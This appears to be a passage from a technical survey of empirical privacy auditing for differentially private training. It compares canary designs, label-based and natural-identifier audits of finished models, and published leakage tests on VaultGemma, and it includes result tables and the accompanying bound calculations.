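Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, tried to adapt this last design by making 1,000 canaries from 1,000 different directions. This was impossible for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose 784-pixel images have only 784 independent directions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the canaries did about as well as ordinary training photographs. Boglioni and colleagues describe using the directions of greatest variance, whereas the original design uses those of least variance, so this was not a clean test of the original idea.

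### Random inputs with random labels

UniAud, the method of Liu and Xiong, uses random data instead of photographs when the aim is to test the training code. Each canary is a vector of 1,000 random numbers with a label drawn at random from 1,000 classes. No pattern connects the inputs to the labels, so a model can fit a canary only by memorising it, and memorising one does little to help it fit another. The loss is close to zero on a memorised canary and about ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 on one the model never trained on, because there it can only guess.

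One version of the inputs uses plain Gaussian noise. Liu and Xiong call the other "orthogonal", but their published recipe draws random vectors, scales each to length 1 and rotates them all together. Neither scaling nor rotation changes the angles between vectors, so these inputs are no closer to perpendicular than the Gaussian ones. Both kinds are nearly perpendicular anyway, since the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 0.03. If the second version works better, the scaling is probably why.

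UniAud also changes the guessing game. The developer trains on all the canaries. Suppose one canary is the input x with label 417. After training, the auditor draws a fresh label for the same input, say 802, and tosses a coin to decide whether to test (x, 417) or (x, 802). The score is the model's loss on the other pair minus its loss on the tested pair. A high score suggests that the tested pair was in the training data, and a low score that the other one was.

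The auditor compares two losses on the same input, so the input's difficulty largely cancels out. This mostly solves the problem of ranking easy and hard canaries together. The auditor still ranks the scores to decide which canaries to skip.

Liu and Xiong state a theorem that the usual one-run bound still holds when the auditor tosses the coin after training, provided that every label is equally likely for every input. The auditor drew 417 and 802 in the same way, so the two could just as easily have come in the opposite order. The result is the same as if the auditor had drawn both labels first and tossed a coin to choose which one to train on, so in effect, random assignment still determines the training data.

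Real labels do not have this symmetry. If the input is a photograph of a frog, the trained label is "frog" and the fresh label is "truck", almost any competent model will score "frog" higher, whether or not it trained on that photograph. The self-comparison is therefore valid only for canaries with random labels.

### Which adjacency a changed label tests

The two datasets in this game have the same size and differ only in one record's label, so the audit tests replacement adjacency, whereas DP-SGD's ε usually refers to add/remove adjacency. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses add/remove because it allows the tightest analysis of DP-SGD.

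In UniAud's results, one audit with 2,000 canaries gave a lower bound of 1.089 at a claimed ε of 1. An auditor who took the claim as an add/remove figure, and ignored that the audit changes a label instead of adding or removing a record, would report a violation. The small excess could be due to chance or to the changed label, because an add/remove ε of 1 allows a replacement ε of up to 2.

If only the label changes, the relevant ε is probably nearer 1.5. Early in training, the model gives all 1,000 labels similar probabilities, so the gradients for two different labels on the same input are almost perpendicular. If both gradients have the maximum length C, they are about √2 · C apart, which is √2 times the largest effect of removing a record. Multiplying μ by √2 raises an ε of 1 to about 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

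### How strong the UniAud audit is

With a claimed ε of 8 and 2,000 canaries, UniAud's best bound was 3.059, from the scaled inputs and a two-layer network. Ordinary photographs gave bounds between 0.10 and 0.98, depending on the dataset and the network, and mislabelled photographs gave bounds between 0.10 and 1.22. A third baseline, in which the auditor also prepared the starting weights on extra data, reached 1.74. Steinke and colleagues' earlier white-box audit reached 3.5 at the same ε with 5,000 canaries.

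The table separates the effects of the inputs, the network and the self-comparison, all at a claimed ε of 8.

| Inputs | Network | 2,000 canaries, no comparison | 2,000 canaries, self-comparison | 10,000 canaries, no comparison | 10,000 canaries, self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled ("orthogonal") | Two-layer | 3.032 | 3.059 | 3.191 | 3.270 |
| Gaussian | Two-layer | 2.362 | 2.707 | 2.096 | 3.780 |
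| Gaussian | CNN | 1.281 | 1.281 | 1.036 | 1.423 |
| Gaussian | ViT-Small | 1.116 | 1.306 | 1.318 | 1.446 |
| Gaussian | ViT-Base | 1.038 | 1.365 | 1.422 | 1.601 |

Liu and Xiong attribute much of their improvement to the self-comparison, but it adds only 0.027 to the best result with 2,000 canaries. It makes a large difference in one case, Gaussian inputs with 10,000 canaries and the two-layer network, where the bound rises from 2.096 to 3.780. The small gain in the first row is reassuring, because if the version without the comparison includes and withholds canaries in the usual way, its bound of 3.032 is an add/remove bound, and the change of adjacency cannot explain the headline result.

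The choice of network matters more. With Gaussian inputs and the self-comparison, replacing the CNN with the two-layer network raised the bound from 1.281 to 2.707. Random canaries did barely better than mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs on the CNN, but nearly twice as well as the best mislabelled photographs on the two vision transformers. Liu and Xiong think the two-layer network does well because its hidden layer is so wide, with 100,000 units by default.

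The bound rose once the canaries' inputs had more dimensions than there were canaries, and the best number of classes was also larger than the number of canaries. The defaults of 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 classes are too low for 2,000 canaries, so the headline figure could probably be improved.

In UniAud's implementation audit, a vision transformer pre-trained on photographs gave lower bounds than one with random starting weights, especially at small ε. Liu and Xiong suggest that pre-trained weights are more robust to noise and need more steps to fit random inputs. Pre-training raised the bounds in Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audits by shrinking the gradients of ordinary examples, which UniAud's implementation audit doesn't have.

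This is an implementation audit, because the auditor chooses the data and the architecture, so it should be judged by whether it can catch faulty code. It cannot do so at a claimed ε of 8, because even perfect guesses on 10,000 canaries give a bound below 8. An auditor looking for faults should have the developer run the same code at a smaller claimed ε, such as 2 or 4, and compare the result with a replacement figure.

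### Optimising photographs through training

To audit a model that has to classify photographs, the auditor needs canaries that fit into its training data. Boglioni and colleagues optimise 1,000 images together. They start from random CIFAR-10 photographs and repeat the following steps 500 times:

1. Split the canaries at random into members and non-members.
2. Train a small network, without privacy, on the ordinary data and the members.
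3. Calculate the members' total loss minus the non-members' total loss. A lower value means that membership is easier to detect.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel would have altered this value after the whole of training, and adjust the pixels to lower it.

The quantity in the fourth step is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the entire training process. The finished canaries look like abstract shapes and patterns. They take 96 to 120 hours to make on one A100 graphics processor, but the auditor can reuse them for other architectures and other values of ε.

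A reviewer of the paper suggested a simpler method, which Boglioni and colleagues call Gradient Max. It alters each image to maximize the norm of the gradient that a single network, trained without differential privacy, has on that image. The table compares four kinds of canary at a claimed ε of 8, using Mahloujifar and colleagues' trade-off-curve analysis. Each value is an average over five runs.

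| Dataset | Starting weights | Random images | Mislabelled images | Metagradient | Gradient Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.405 | 0.225 | 0.732 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained | 0.687 | 0.632 | 1.207 | 1.793 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pre-trained | 0.354 | 0.187 | 1.286 | 1.303 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.669 | 0.485 |
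| MNIST | Pre-trained | 0.321 | 0.099 | 1.465 | 0.924 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 0.022 | 0.141 | 0.682 | 0.453 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pre-trained | 0.056 | 0.398 | 1.483 | 0.227 |

Metagradient canaries beat both standard kinds in every row, often by a factor of three or more. Gradient Max did even better on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100 and worse on the two simpler datasets. It considers each image separately, so at least on CIFAR-10, most of the available gain seems to come from making canaries conspicuous. At a claimed ε of 1, metagradient canaries never averaged more than 0.14.

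These figures are somewhat too high, because Boglioni and colleagues tried every multiple of ten as the number of guesses and kept the best bound. For their canaries, the trade-off-curve analysis usually gave higher bounds than Steinke and colleagues' theorem, for example 0.732 against 0.392 on CIFAR-10. Adjacency may account for part of that difference, because Boglioni and colleagues' version of the trade-off-curve audit pairs the canaries and trains on one of each pair, so changing a coin flip replaces one record with another.

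### Selecting and adjusting canaries to limit interference

Unlike the metagradient objective, IBIS, the method in *Detectability without Interference*, directly targets low interference between canaries. It first selects suitable photographs from the training data and then alters their pixels.

The selection uses influence functions, which estimate how removing one example would change a model without retraining it. For a simple convex model and a score equal to minus the loss, the influence of example z′ on the score of example z is

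I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. When z and z′ are the same example, the formula measures how much training on that example changes its own score, the effect the auditor wants to detect. When they are different, it measures interference.

IBIS keeps the 10,000 training examples with the greatest influence on themselves and takes the top one as the first canary. It then adds canaries one at a time, each time picking the candidate with the highest ratio of its influence on itself to the largest influence that any canary already chosen has on it. Influence from ordinary training examples does not matter, because they are always in the training data and shift a canary's score by the same amount whichever canaries the coin flips include.

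The second stage has two levels. At the inner level, a model trains on the ordinary data and all the canaries. At the outer level, IBIS alters the canaries' pixels to widen the gap between this model's loss on them and that of a reference model trained without them. It also penalizes pairs of canaries with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes from an image just before its final layer. The penalty is the squared inner product of the two embeddings, so it is zero when they are perpendicular.

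A result for least-squares regression motivates this penalty. Let X be the matrix of ordinary training inputs and K = XᵀX. Adding a canary with input x₁ to the training data changes the loss on a second canary, with input x₂, by

γ · x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂,

where γ depends on both canaries and the fitted model. If x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ is zero, the first canary has no effect on the second. The final layer of a neural network is also a linear function, but of the embeddings, so the same reasoning suggests making the embeddings perpendicular. It is only an approximation, because the earlier layers also change during training and the penalty leaves out K⁻¹.

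The penalty reduced interference. On CIFAR-10 models trained without privacy, the effect of including a canary varied about a tenth as much with the choice of other canaries, and the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate rose from 11% to 31%. Mislabelled photographs reached 22% and random ones 5%, which is no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, IBIS did only slightly better than mislabelled photographs, at 35% against 33%.

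Training for these models used data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images, and averaged the model weights over time. Without both, IBIS and mislabelled canaries each reached 100%, so the test could not have shown a difference between them.

IBIS also takes much less computing time than the metagradient method, because it keeps updating one model instead of training a new one for every change to the canaries. Making 1,000 canaries for CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours. The metagradient canaries took about 100 hours to make and gave a true positive rate of 15% in the same test, lower than the rate for mislabelled photographs.

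The advantage in detection largely disappeared when the researchers trained with DP-SGD. The table gives the average lower bound on ε and its standard deviation over 15 runs on CIFAR-10.

| Claimed ε | IBIS | Metagradient | Mislabelled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 ± 0.38 | 0.86 ± 0.30 | 0.45 ± 0.43 | 0.21 ± 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.21 ± 0.21 | 0.38 ± 0.32 | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.18 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.31 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.17 |
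| 1 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.09 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.14 |

The result at ε = 10 uses a version of IBIS that accounts for gradient clipping. Without that adjustment, the average was 0.72. At ε = 4, random photographs did as well as IBIS. Reducing interference seems to help little once the privacy noise is strong enough to hide most of each canary's own effect.

IBIS also still falls short of multi-run audits. For models trained without privacy, *Detectability without Interference* compares IBIS with a single optimised canary tested over 1,288 training runs. The multi-run audit had a true positive rate of 72%, against 31% for IBIS, but took about 170 hours of graphics-processor time, against 1.3 hours for IBIS. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the first is for one very detectable canary across many models and the second is an average over 1,000 canaries in one model.

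### New tokens for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Earlier auditors often used sequences of random tokens as canaries. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made canaries easier to detect by adding tokens to the vocabulary that appear only in the canaries. Each canary is a prefix followed by one secret token, and the auditor checks how strongly the trained model predicts that token after the prefix.

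The method relies on the embedding table, which has a separate row of parameters for each token. According to Panda and colleagues, training updates only the rows of tokens that occur in the data, so a model behaves very differently on new tokens it was trained on than on new tokens it wasn't. This is about as close as a black-box auditor can get to giving each canary its own coordinate. One of their tests supports this explanation. When they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, the lower bound was 0.74 if the embedding table was also trained and 0.05 if it was frozen.

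The audits used 1,000 canaries, 100 guesses and a claimed ε of 4. On PersonaChat, a set of conversations, new-token canaries gave a bound of 0.84 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 1.29 for the largest. On restaurant descriptions, they gave 1.24 for the smallest model. Across four combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method, the smallest model's bound averaged 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random tokens. In one of the four, canaries built from existing tokens that rarely follow one another did better than new tokens, with a bound of 1.29.

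The bound of about 1.3 also depends on favourable training conditions. Panda and colleagues changed them one at a time for the smallest GPT-2 model on PersonaChat, starting from the bound of 0.84:

- Prefixes taken from real conversations, instead of random tokens, lowered it to 0.63.
- Including each example in a batch with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1 lowered it to 0.43.
- Training on the whole sequence, and not just on the secret token, lowered it to zero.
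- Cutting training from 1,000 steps to 10 also lowered it to zero, while 100 steps gave 0.91.

With 10 steps, each canary appears in training about once on average. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, so this audit would probably find nothing in such a run at the same ε.

UniAud's version for language models also uses new tokens. It draws two at random for each canary, repeating the first throughout the prefix and the second for the rest of the sequence. The auditor compares the model's loss on this sequence with its loss on one that has the same prefix but a freshly drawn second token. Language models learn repetition easily, so the canary is easy to memorise. Liu and Xiong ran both designs with the same training settings. They reproduced a bound of about 1.3 for the earlier canaries at ε = 4 and got higher bounds with their own at every number of canaries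 they tried. UniAud's loss comparison also replaces part of a record, so the warning about adjacency applies here.

### Canaries that look like real records

A new token cannot occur in a customer's message. Panda and colleagues argue that the DP-SGD guarantee also covers models with untrained tokens. This is a good defence of using new tokens to audit an implementation, but auditing a model requires more realistic text.

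Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use a language model to write the canaries. They ask it for emails and raise its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. At moderate temperatures, the emails are odd but mostly grammatical. The auditor needs to know only the format of the private data, and can read the canaries without seeing anyone's messages.

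They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails, a public collection of a company's internal messages. Canaries generated at high temperature were the easiest to detect. Completely random tokens did worse unless each canary appeared 30 times, which suggests that text can be too random for a model to memorise during lightweight fine-tuning. UniAud's random inputs work well partly because the auditor can choose a network with enough capacity for them.

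Most of these tests used models trained without privacy, and in the main tests each canary appeared ten times. Such an audit measures the protection given to a group of ten identical records, which is weaker than the protection given to one. In smaller tests with DP-SGD, Mitchell and colleagues found settings where only their canaries gave an estimated μ above 1.35. A μ of 1.35 corresponds to an ε of roughly 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so the result does not show that the canaries would work under strong privacy.

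Realistic canaries may also be harder for a developer to remove. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that drops unusual examples during training. The filter scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model, and they prove that the usual ε still holds. With the filter, audits using existing image canaries gave lower bounds on ε close to zero. Canaries designed to get past the filter gave larger bounds in some cases, but these were still smaller than the bounds from audits without the filter. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered training leaks less or different canaries would reveal more leakage.

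## Auditing a finished model with newly generated comparison data

An auditor who gets access to a model only after its release cannot put canaries into its training data. Even Liu and Xiong's UniAud, which makes its random choices after training, needs canaries in the data beforehand. Two newer methods don't require the auditor to add canaries. They use details in the developer's data that could easily have been different, such as whether a person clicked on an advertisement or which digits appear in a random code. The auditor generates a new value for such a detail and tests whether the model reveals which value is real.

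### Tossing the coin after training

The game goes like this:

1. The developer trains the model on the data as they are.
2. For each training record in the audit, the auditor generates an alternative to the real item.
3. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each record and shows the attacker either the real item or the alternative.
4. The attacker uses the model to guess which of the two it is, or abstains.
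5. The auditor counts the right guesses and calculates a bound on ε.

A one-run audit can use each coin to decide which of two records the developer trains on. In an audit after training, the real item is already fixed, and the coin decides only what the attacker sees. The attacker's position is the same in both audits if the real item and the alternative are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of anything the attacker knows apart from the model. The attacker then starts with even odds, and the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the one-run limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) on the chance that each guess is correct still holds.

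If the real records and the generated alternatives are not exchangeable, the lower bound on ε can be too high. Suppose an attacker can spot the alternatives 80% of the time without the model, which is odds of 4 to 1. A model with ε = 1 can raise those odds to 10.9 to 1, so the attacker is right up to 92% of the time. An auditor who assumes the odds started even would calculate ε ≥ ln 10.9 ≈ 2.4. The excess is ln 4 ≈ 1.4, and it would appear even if the model leaked nothing.

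This is why both methods replace only a small part of each record. A method called PANORAMIA tries to generate whole photographs or documents that nobody can tell from real ones, which is much harder. Using real non-members has a similar problem, because they often differ from the members in ways unrelated to the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* proposes corrections for these differences.

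### Generating alternative labels

Label differential privacy protects only the label of each record and treats the rest as public. It suits advertising, where a company may already know which advertisement a person saw, but whether they clicked on it is sensitive. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) audit this guarantee on finished models in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*.

Their alternative labels come from a separate reference model that did not train on the records in the audit. If the reference model gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a frog, 6% of being a cat and 4% of being a deer, the auditor draws the alternative label with those probabilities. If the probabilities are right, the real label and the alternative have the same distribution.

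A company that keeps updating a model with new data can use an earlier checkpoint as the reference and audit the records that arrived later. It doesn't need to train an extra model or withhold any data, and it can include every new record in the audit.

Many of these records tell the auditor nothing, because the alternative label is the same as the real one. If 3% of people click, the two labels differ for at most about 6% of records. The attacker's score therefore favours surprising labels. If the audited model gives the label on show a probability p and the reference model gives it q, the score is

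(p − q) · (1 − q)².

A label with q = 0.02 and p = 0.90 scores 0.85, because the audited model assigns it a high probability and the reference model assigns it a low one. A label with q = 0.95 and p = 0.99 scores 0.0001, and the attacker abstains.

Kalemaj and colleagues state their result for a variant of add/remove adjacency that compares training on the real label with training on one drawn by the reference model. Developers often make the stronger promise that replacing a label with any other label changes little. That promise also covers a randomly drawn replacement, so a bound above the claimed ε would refute it too.

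### How much imperfect imitation costs

The reference model's probabilities are never exactly right. The theorem accounts for this error with a term τ, the largest total variation distance between the real and generated label distributions for any record. For a yes-or-no label, the distance is the difference between the real and generated probabilities of a yes. If a person's real chance of clicking is 3% and the reference model estimates it at 4%, the distance is 0.01.

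The theorem adds τ to the false positive rate before applying the trade-off curve. Under Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 1.8%. With τ = 0.01, the theorem uses a false positive rate of 1.1% and the limit rises to 9.8%, so a true positive rate between 1.8% and 9.8% no longer counts as evidence of excess leakage.

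The allowance is this large because, if τ = 0.01, up to 1% of the labels might be recognisable, without the model, as real or generated. An auditor who guesses only on the most extreme 1% of records might be guessing on exactly those records. In simulations with true ε values of 0.5, 2 and 4, Kalemaj and colleagues found that the measured ε was close to zero once τ reached 0.01. They add that making more guesses can help when τ is large, and that a different measure of distance might give a less conservative theorem.

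For real data, they set τ to zero. They argue that the theorem also holds if τ measures how well a particular attacker can tell real labels from generated ones before seeing the audited model. If the reference model is the best classifier the attacker can get, the attacker cannot spot the reference model's mistakes.

This argument is reasonable for advertisement clicks, which depend largely on chance, and a good model's probability may be about as much as anyone can know. It is much weaker for photographs, because the picture almost completely determines the label. Anyone can see that a frog labelled "truck" has a generated label. A reference model that is right 92% of the time would produce visibly wrong labels for roughly 8% of photographs, so the average distance would be about 0.08, far above the level at which the simulated bounds vanished.

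The audited model is also a good classifier, so it may recognise a frog that the reference model mistakes for a truck. It may have learned to do so from other frogs, without ever using this photograph's label in training, but the audit would still count its success as leakage. An auditor can check for this by playing the same game with photographs that neither model trained on, where any success above chance must come from the labels rather than from leakage. Kalemaj and colleagues made a related check on artificial data with a known label distribution. Labels from a simple reference model gave about the same bounds as labels from the true distribution, but that distribution was easy to learn.

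### Results for photographs and clicks

For CIFAR-10, they trained the reference model on half of the 50,000 training photographs and the audited model on the other half, then played the game with 10,000 records. They tested three training algorithms. LP-1ST randomly changes some labels, favouring labels that are likely under a prior, and it appears twice because the prior can come from other data. In PATE-FM, several models trained on separate sets of labels take a noisy vote to label the data for a final model. ALIBI adds Laplace noise to the labels and then estimates the original labels. Each bound is an average over 100 repetitions with new coin flips and new alternative labels.

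| Algorithm | Bound, no privacy | Bound, ε = 10 | Bound, ε = 1 | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-1ST | 2.13 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 91.3% | 91.1% | 60.4% |
| LP-1ST, prior from other data | 2.26 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 92.1% | 91.5% | 87.9% |
| PATE-FM | 2.42 | 2.22 | 0.79 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| ALIBI | 2.53 | 2.18 | 0.67 | 90.1% | 87.1% | 66.9% |

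At ε = 10, the bounds are between 1.86 and 2.22, only slightly below the 2.13 to 2.53 for training without privacy. An auditor who gets a bound of about 2 from this audit therefore cannot tell whether the model has a guarantee of ε = 10 or none at all.

The guarantee is part of the problem. With ten classes and ε = 10, plain randomised response keeps each label with probability e^10/(e^10 + 9), or 99.96%. It would change about ten of the 25,000 training labels, so the model would be almost the same as one trained without privacy. At ε = 1, it would keep only 23% of the labels.

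The PATE-FM results also reduce the worry about τ. The model was 91.3% accurate at ε = 1 and 92.5% accurate without privacy, but the bound was 0.79 with privacy and 2.42 without. If the audit mostly measured how well a model classifies photographs it has not seen, two models with such similar accuracy should have had similar bounds. Most of the 2.42 is therefore probably real memorisation, although a few tenths could come from imperfect imitation.

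Two statistical choices may also raise the figures. The researchers tried 100 different numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound. When they always guessed on 1% of the records, the bounds at ε = 10 fell slightly, to between 1.78 and 2.16. They also assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve to calculate ε, but neither randomly changed labels nor Laplace noise produces such a curve.

The second dataset, from the advertising company Criteo, records whether people clicked on advertisements. The reference model trained on one day's data and the audited model on the next day's, with a million records from each day. The game used 200,000 records.

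| Claimed ε | Range of bounds across algorithms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.34–0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 |
| 4 | 1.04–1.28 |
| 8 | 1.26–1.48 |
| No privacy | 1.31–1.60 |

The bounds rise with ε up to about 4 and then level off. The low bounds at the top of the table come from models of little use. At ε = 2 and below, every model had a log-loss of at least 0.156, which is worse than the log-loss of about 0.135 from predicting a 3% chance of a click for everyone.

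Label audits gave results similar to those of a membership inference attack that also used the reference model to adjust for difficulty. On a third dataset, of three million tweets labelled as positive or negative, the label audit of a model without privacy gave a bound of 2.34, compared with 0.72 from the adjusted membership attack and 2.52 from a stronger membership attack. Unlike the label audit, membership attacks need records that the developer kept out of training.

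A low bound from a label audit does not show whether a model leaks the rest of the record. A model could memorise every photograph it trained on, or a person's whole browsing history, without revealing any labels. The method is also a poor fit for language models, because they learn to predict every word of a document.

### Random strings that are already in the data

For language models, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, found that web pages and computer code contain many random-looking strings that an auditor can imitate almost perfectly. Examples include cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, the fixed-length codes that programmers use to identify files. An MD5 hash has 32 digits, each from 0 to 9 or a to f. The file determines the hash, but nobody can guess it from the surrounding text, and any other 32 digits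 would have been just as likely.

The auditor finds such a string in the training data, keeps the text around it and generates replacements in the same format. Even small differences in format can mislead the test. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings with the wrong mix of upper and lower case, their tests gave strong signals for data the model had never trained on. They also discarded strings that only looked like identifiers, such as runs of consecutive digits, and checked that simple classifiers could not pick out the real strings without the language model.

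Generating strings takes very little compute, so the auditor can compare each real string with many alternatives at once. The attacker ranks c candidates, one real and c − 1 generated, from most to least likely to have been in the training data. A guess counts as right if the real string is among the top r.

The limit on such guesses follows from Bayes' rule. All c candidates are equally likely before the attacker sees the model. Under replacement adjacency, the model's output is at most e^ε times as likely with one candidate in the training data as with any other. The probability that a given candidate is the real one can therefore rise to no more than

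1/(1 + (c − 1)e^(−ε)) = e^ε/(c − 1 + e^ε),

and the probability that the real string is among the top r is at most

r · e^ε/(c − 1 + e^ε).

With r = 1, this is the familiar e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when c = 2, and it is e^ε/(31 + e^ε) when c = 32.

| ε | Highest success rate, 2 candidates | Highest success rate, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |
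| 8 | 99.97% | 99.0% |

Suppose that there are 197 strings and the attacker puts the real one first in 40 of the 32-candidate sets, a success rate of 20%. A binomial count reaches 40 or more with 5% probability when p = 0.158, so for δ = 0

ε ≥ ln(31 × 0.158/0.842) ≈ 1.76.

To get the same bound from pairs, the attacker would have to be right about 90% of the time.

Larger sets also raise the highest bound an audit can report. Sets of size c raise it by ln(c − 1) compared with pairs. If all 197 guesses are right, the bound is 4.2 with pairs and 7.6 with sets of 32. A bound of 7.6 is higher than a standard one-run audit can report with 2,000 canaries.

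Pairs work better than larger sets when ε is small. A perfect attack on an algorithm with ε = 1 would typically give a bound of about 0.72 with 197 pairs and 0.54 with 197 sets of 32. With sets of 32, the attack would succeed 8% of the time and random guessing 3%, and these rates are hard to tell apart with so few strings. The correction for δ also grows with the total number of candidates. At δ = 10⁻⁴, the auditor must allow for 0.04 expected outright privacy failures with 197 pairs, but 0.63 with 197 sets of 32. An auditor who generated thousands of alternatives per string would need a much smaller δ.

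### Testing the ranking on language models

Rossi and colleagues found no suitable open model pretrained with differential privacy, so they used DP-SGD to fine-tune Pythia, a family of open language models. The training data were 197 passages of computer code, each with one identifier, from the test portion of the Pile, a large public text collection. Pythia's pretraining had used the rest of the Pile but not that portion. Fine-tuning made 20 passes through the data for each model, with δ = 10⁻⁴. The table gives the average bound over four runs for the largest model they fine-tuned, which has one billion parameters.

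| Claimed ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| No privacy | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

At ε = 5, increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 32 raised the bound twentyfold. This would make sense if the model had memorised about one string in six and learned nothing about the others. The attacker would then choose correctly from 58% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, but from 19% of sets of 32, about six times the chance rate.

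The bounds are less informative about how much noise the training used, rising only from 1.76 to 2.18 as ε went from 5 to 100. They are also slightly too high, because the researchers tried two ways of scoring the strings and reported the better result.

The set-up was very favourable to the auditor because the dataset was tiny and training went through it 20 times. A pretraining run has billions of passages and may use each one only a few times.

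A check on unseen data supports the claim that the generated strings are good imitations. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model that had not been fine-tuned ranked a real string from the test code above a generated one between 50.3% and 51.5% of the time, depending on the scoring method, where chance is 50%. If a few strings were recognisable and the rest were not, a rate of 51.5% would mean that about 3% were recognisable, far too few to explain a bound of 1.76.

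The same model scored up to 71.8% on strings from code but no more than 50.8% on strings from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites. It had trained on both sets of strings without any privacy protection, so a result close to chance is weak evidence that a model is private.

Because the bound assumes replacement adjacency, an auditor should compare it with a replacement ε, as with UniAud's changed labels.

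A bigger limitation is that the strings are unlike sensitive personal information. Rossi and colleagues found 30,637 identifiers in the Pile. About three-quarters of those in its training portion came from code and Stack Exchange, and only four came from its collection of Enron emails. A hash is long, unpredictable and of no personal interest. It may be easier or harder for a model to memorise than a sentence about someone's illness, and the audit does not show which. The audit does show whether training code leaks rare details of some records, so it is better suited to catching a faulty implementation than to estimating the risk to the people in the data.

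### Audits of openly released private models

The obvious model on which to test these methods is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released openly in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and two datasets are adjacent if they differ by blanking out one sequence. No published study appears to have used generated labels or natural identifiers to put a lower bound on the ε of VaultGemma's pretraining.

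Google's own test measured extraction by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model the researchers tested, all trained without differential privacy, produced some. The blog post *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal* rightly points out that such a test gives no lower bound on ε, because it has no alternative continuations to provide a false positive rate and because a model can reveal that a text was in its training data without being able to reproduce it.

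In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, working outside Google, ran a harder extraction test. They chose 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. In one case, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash and produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 hexadecimal digits is about one in 10²⁴, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data.

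This does not contradict the guarantee, which treats repeated sequences as separate records. If five sequences contain the same hash, the guarantee for all five together weakens to ε = 10 at δ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Nobody outside Google knows how often these passages occur in VaultGemma's training data, and the numbers for the Pile are only a rough guide. Ranking such a hash against generated strings and comparing the result with ε = 2 would be a mistake. Near-duplicates of a passage cause the same problem.

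Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned VaultGemma and three other small models on data that included email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Without differential privacy, the other three models each revealed at least half of the items at some repetition count, two of them at ten copies. VaultGemma did not reach that level at any count. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any of the items. These results measure leakage of the fine-tuning data, so they provide little evidence about whether VaultGemma's pretraining met its privacy guarantee.

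Auditing the pretraining would need Google's help, because the auditor has to know which strings were in the data and how often each appeared. Google could search its training sequences for hashes that occur only once, generate 31 alternatives for each, and publish how the model ranks each real hash against its alternatives. Under replacement adjacency, the guarantee allows an ε of up to 4, so the real hash could rank first in up to 64% of the sets without violating the guarantee.

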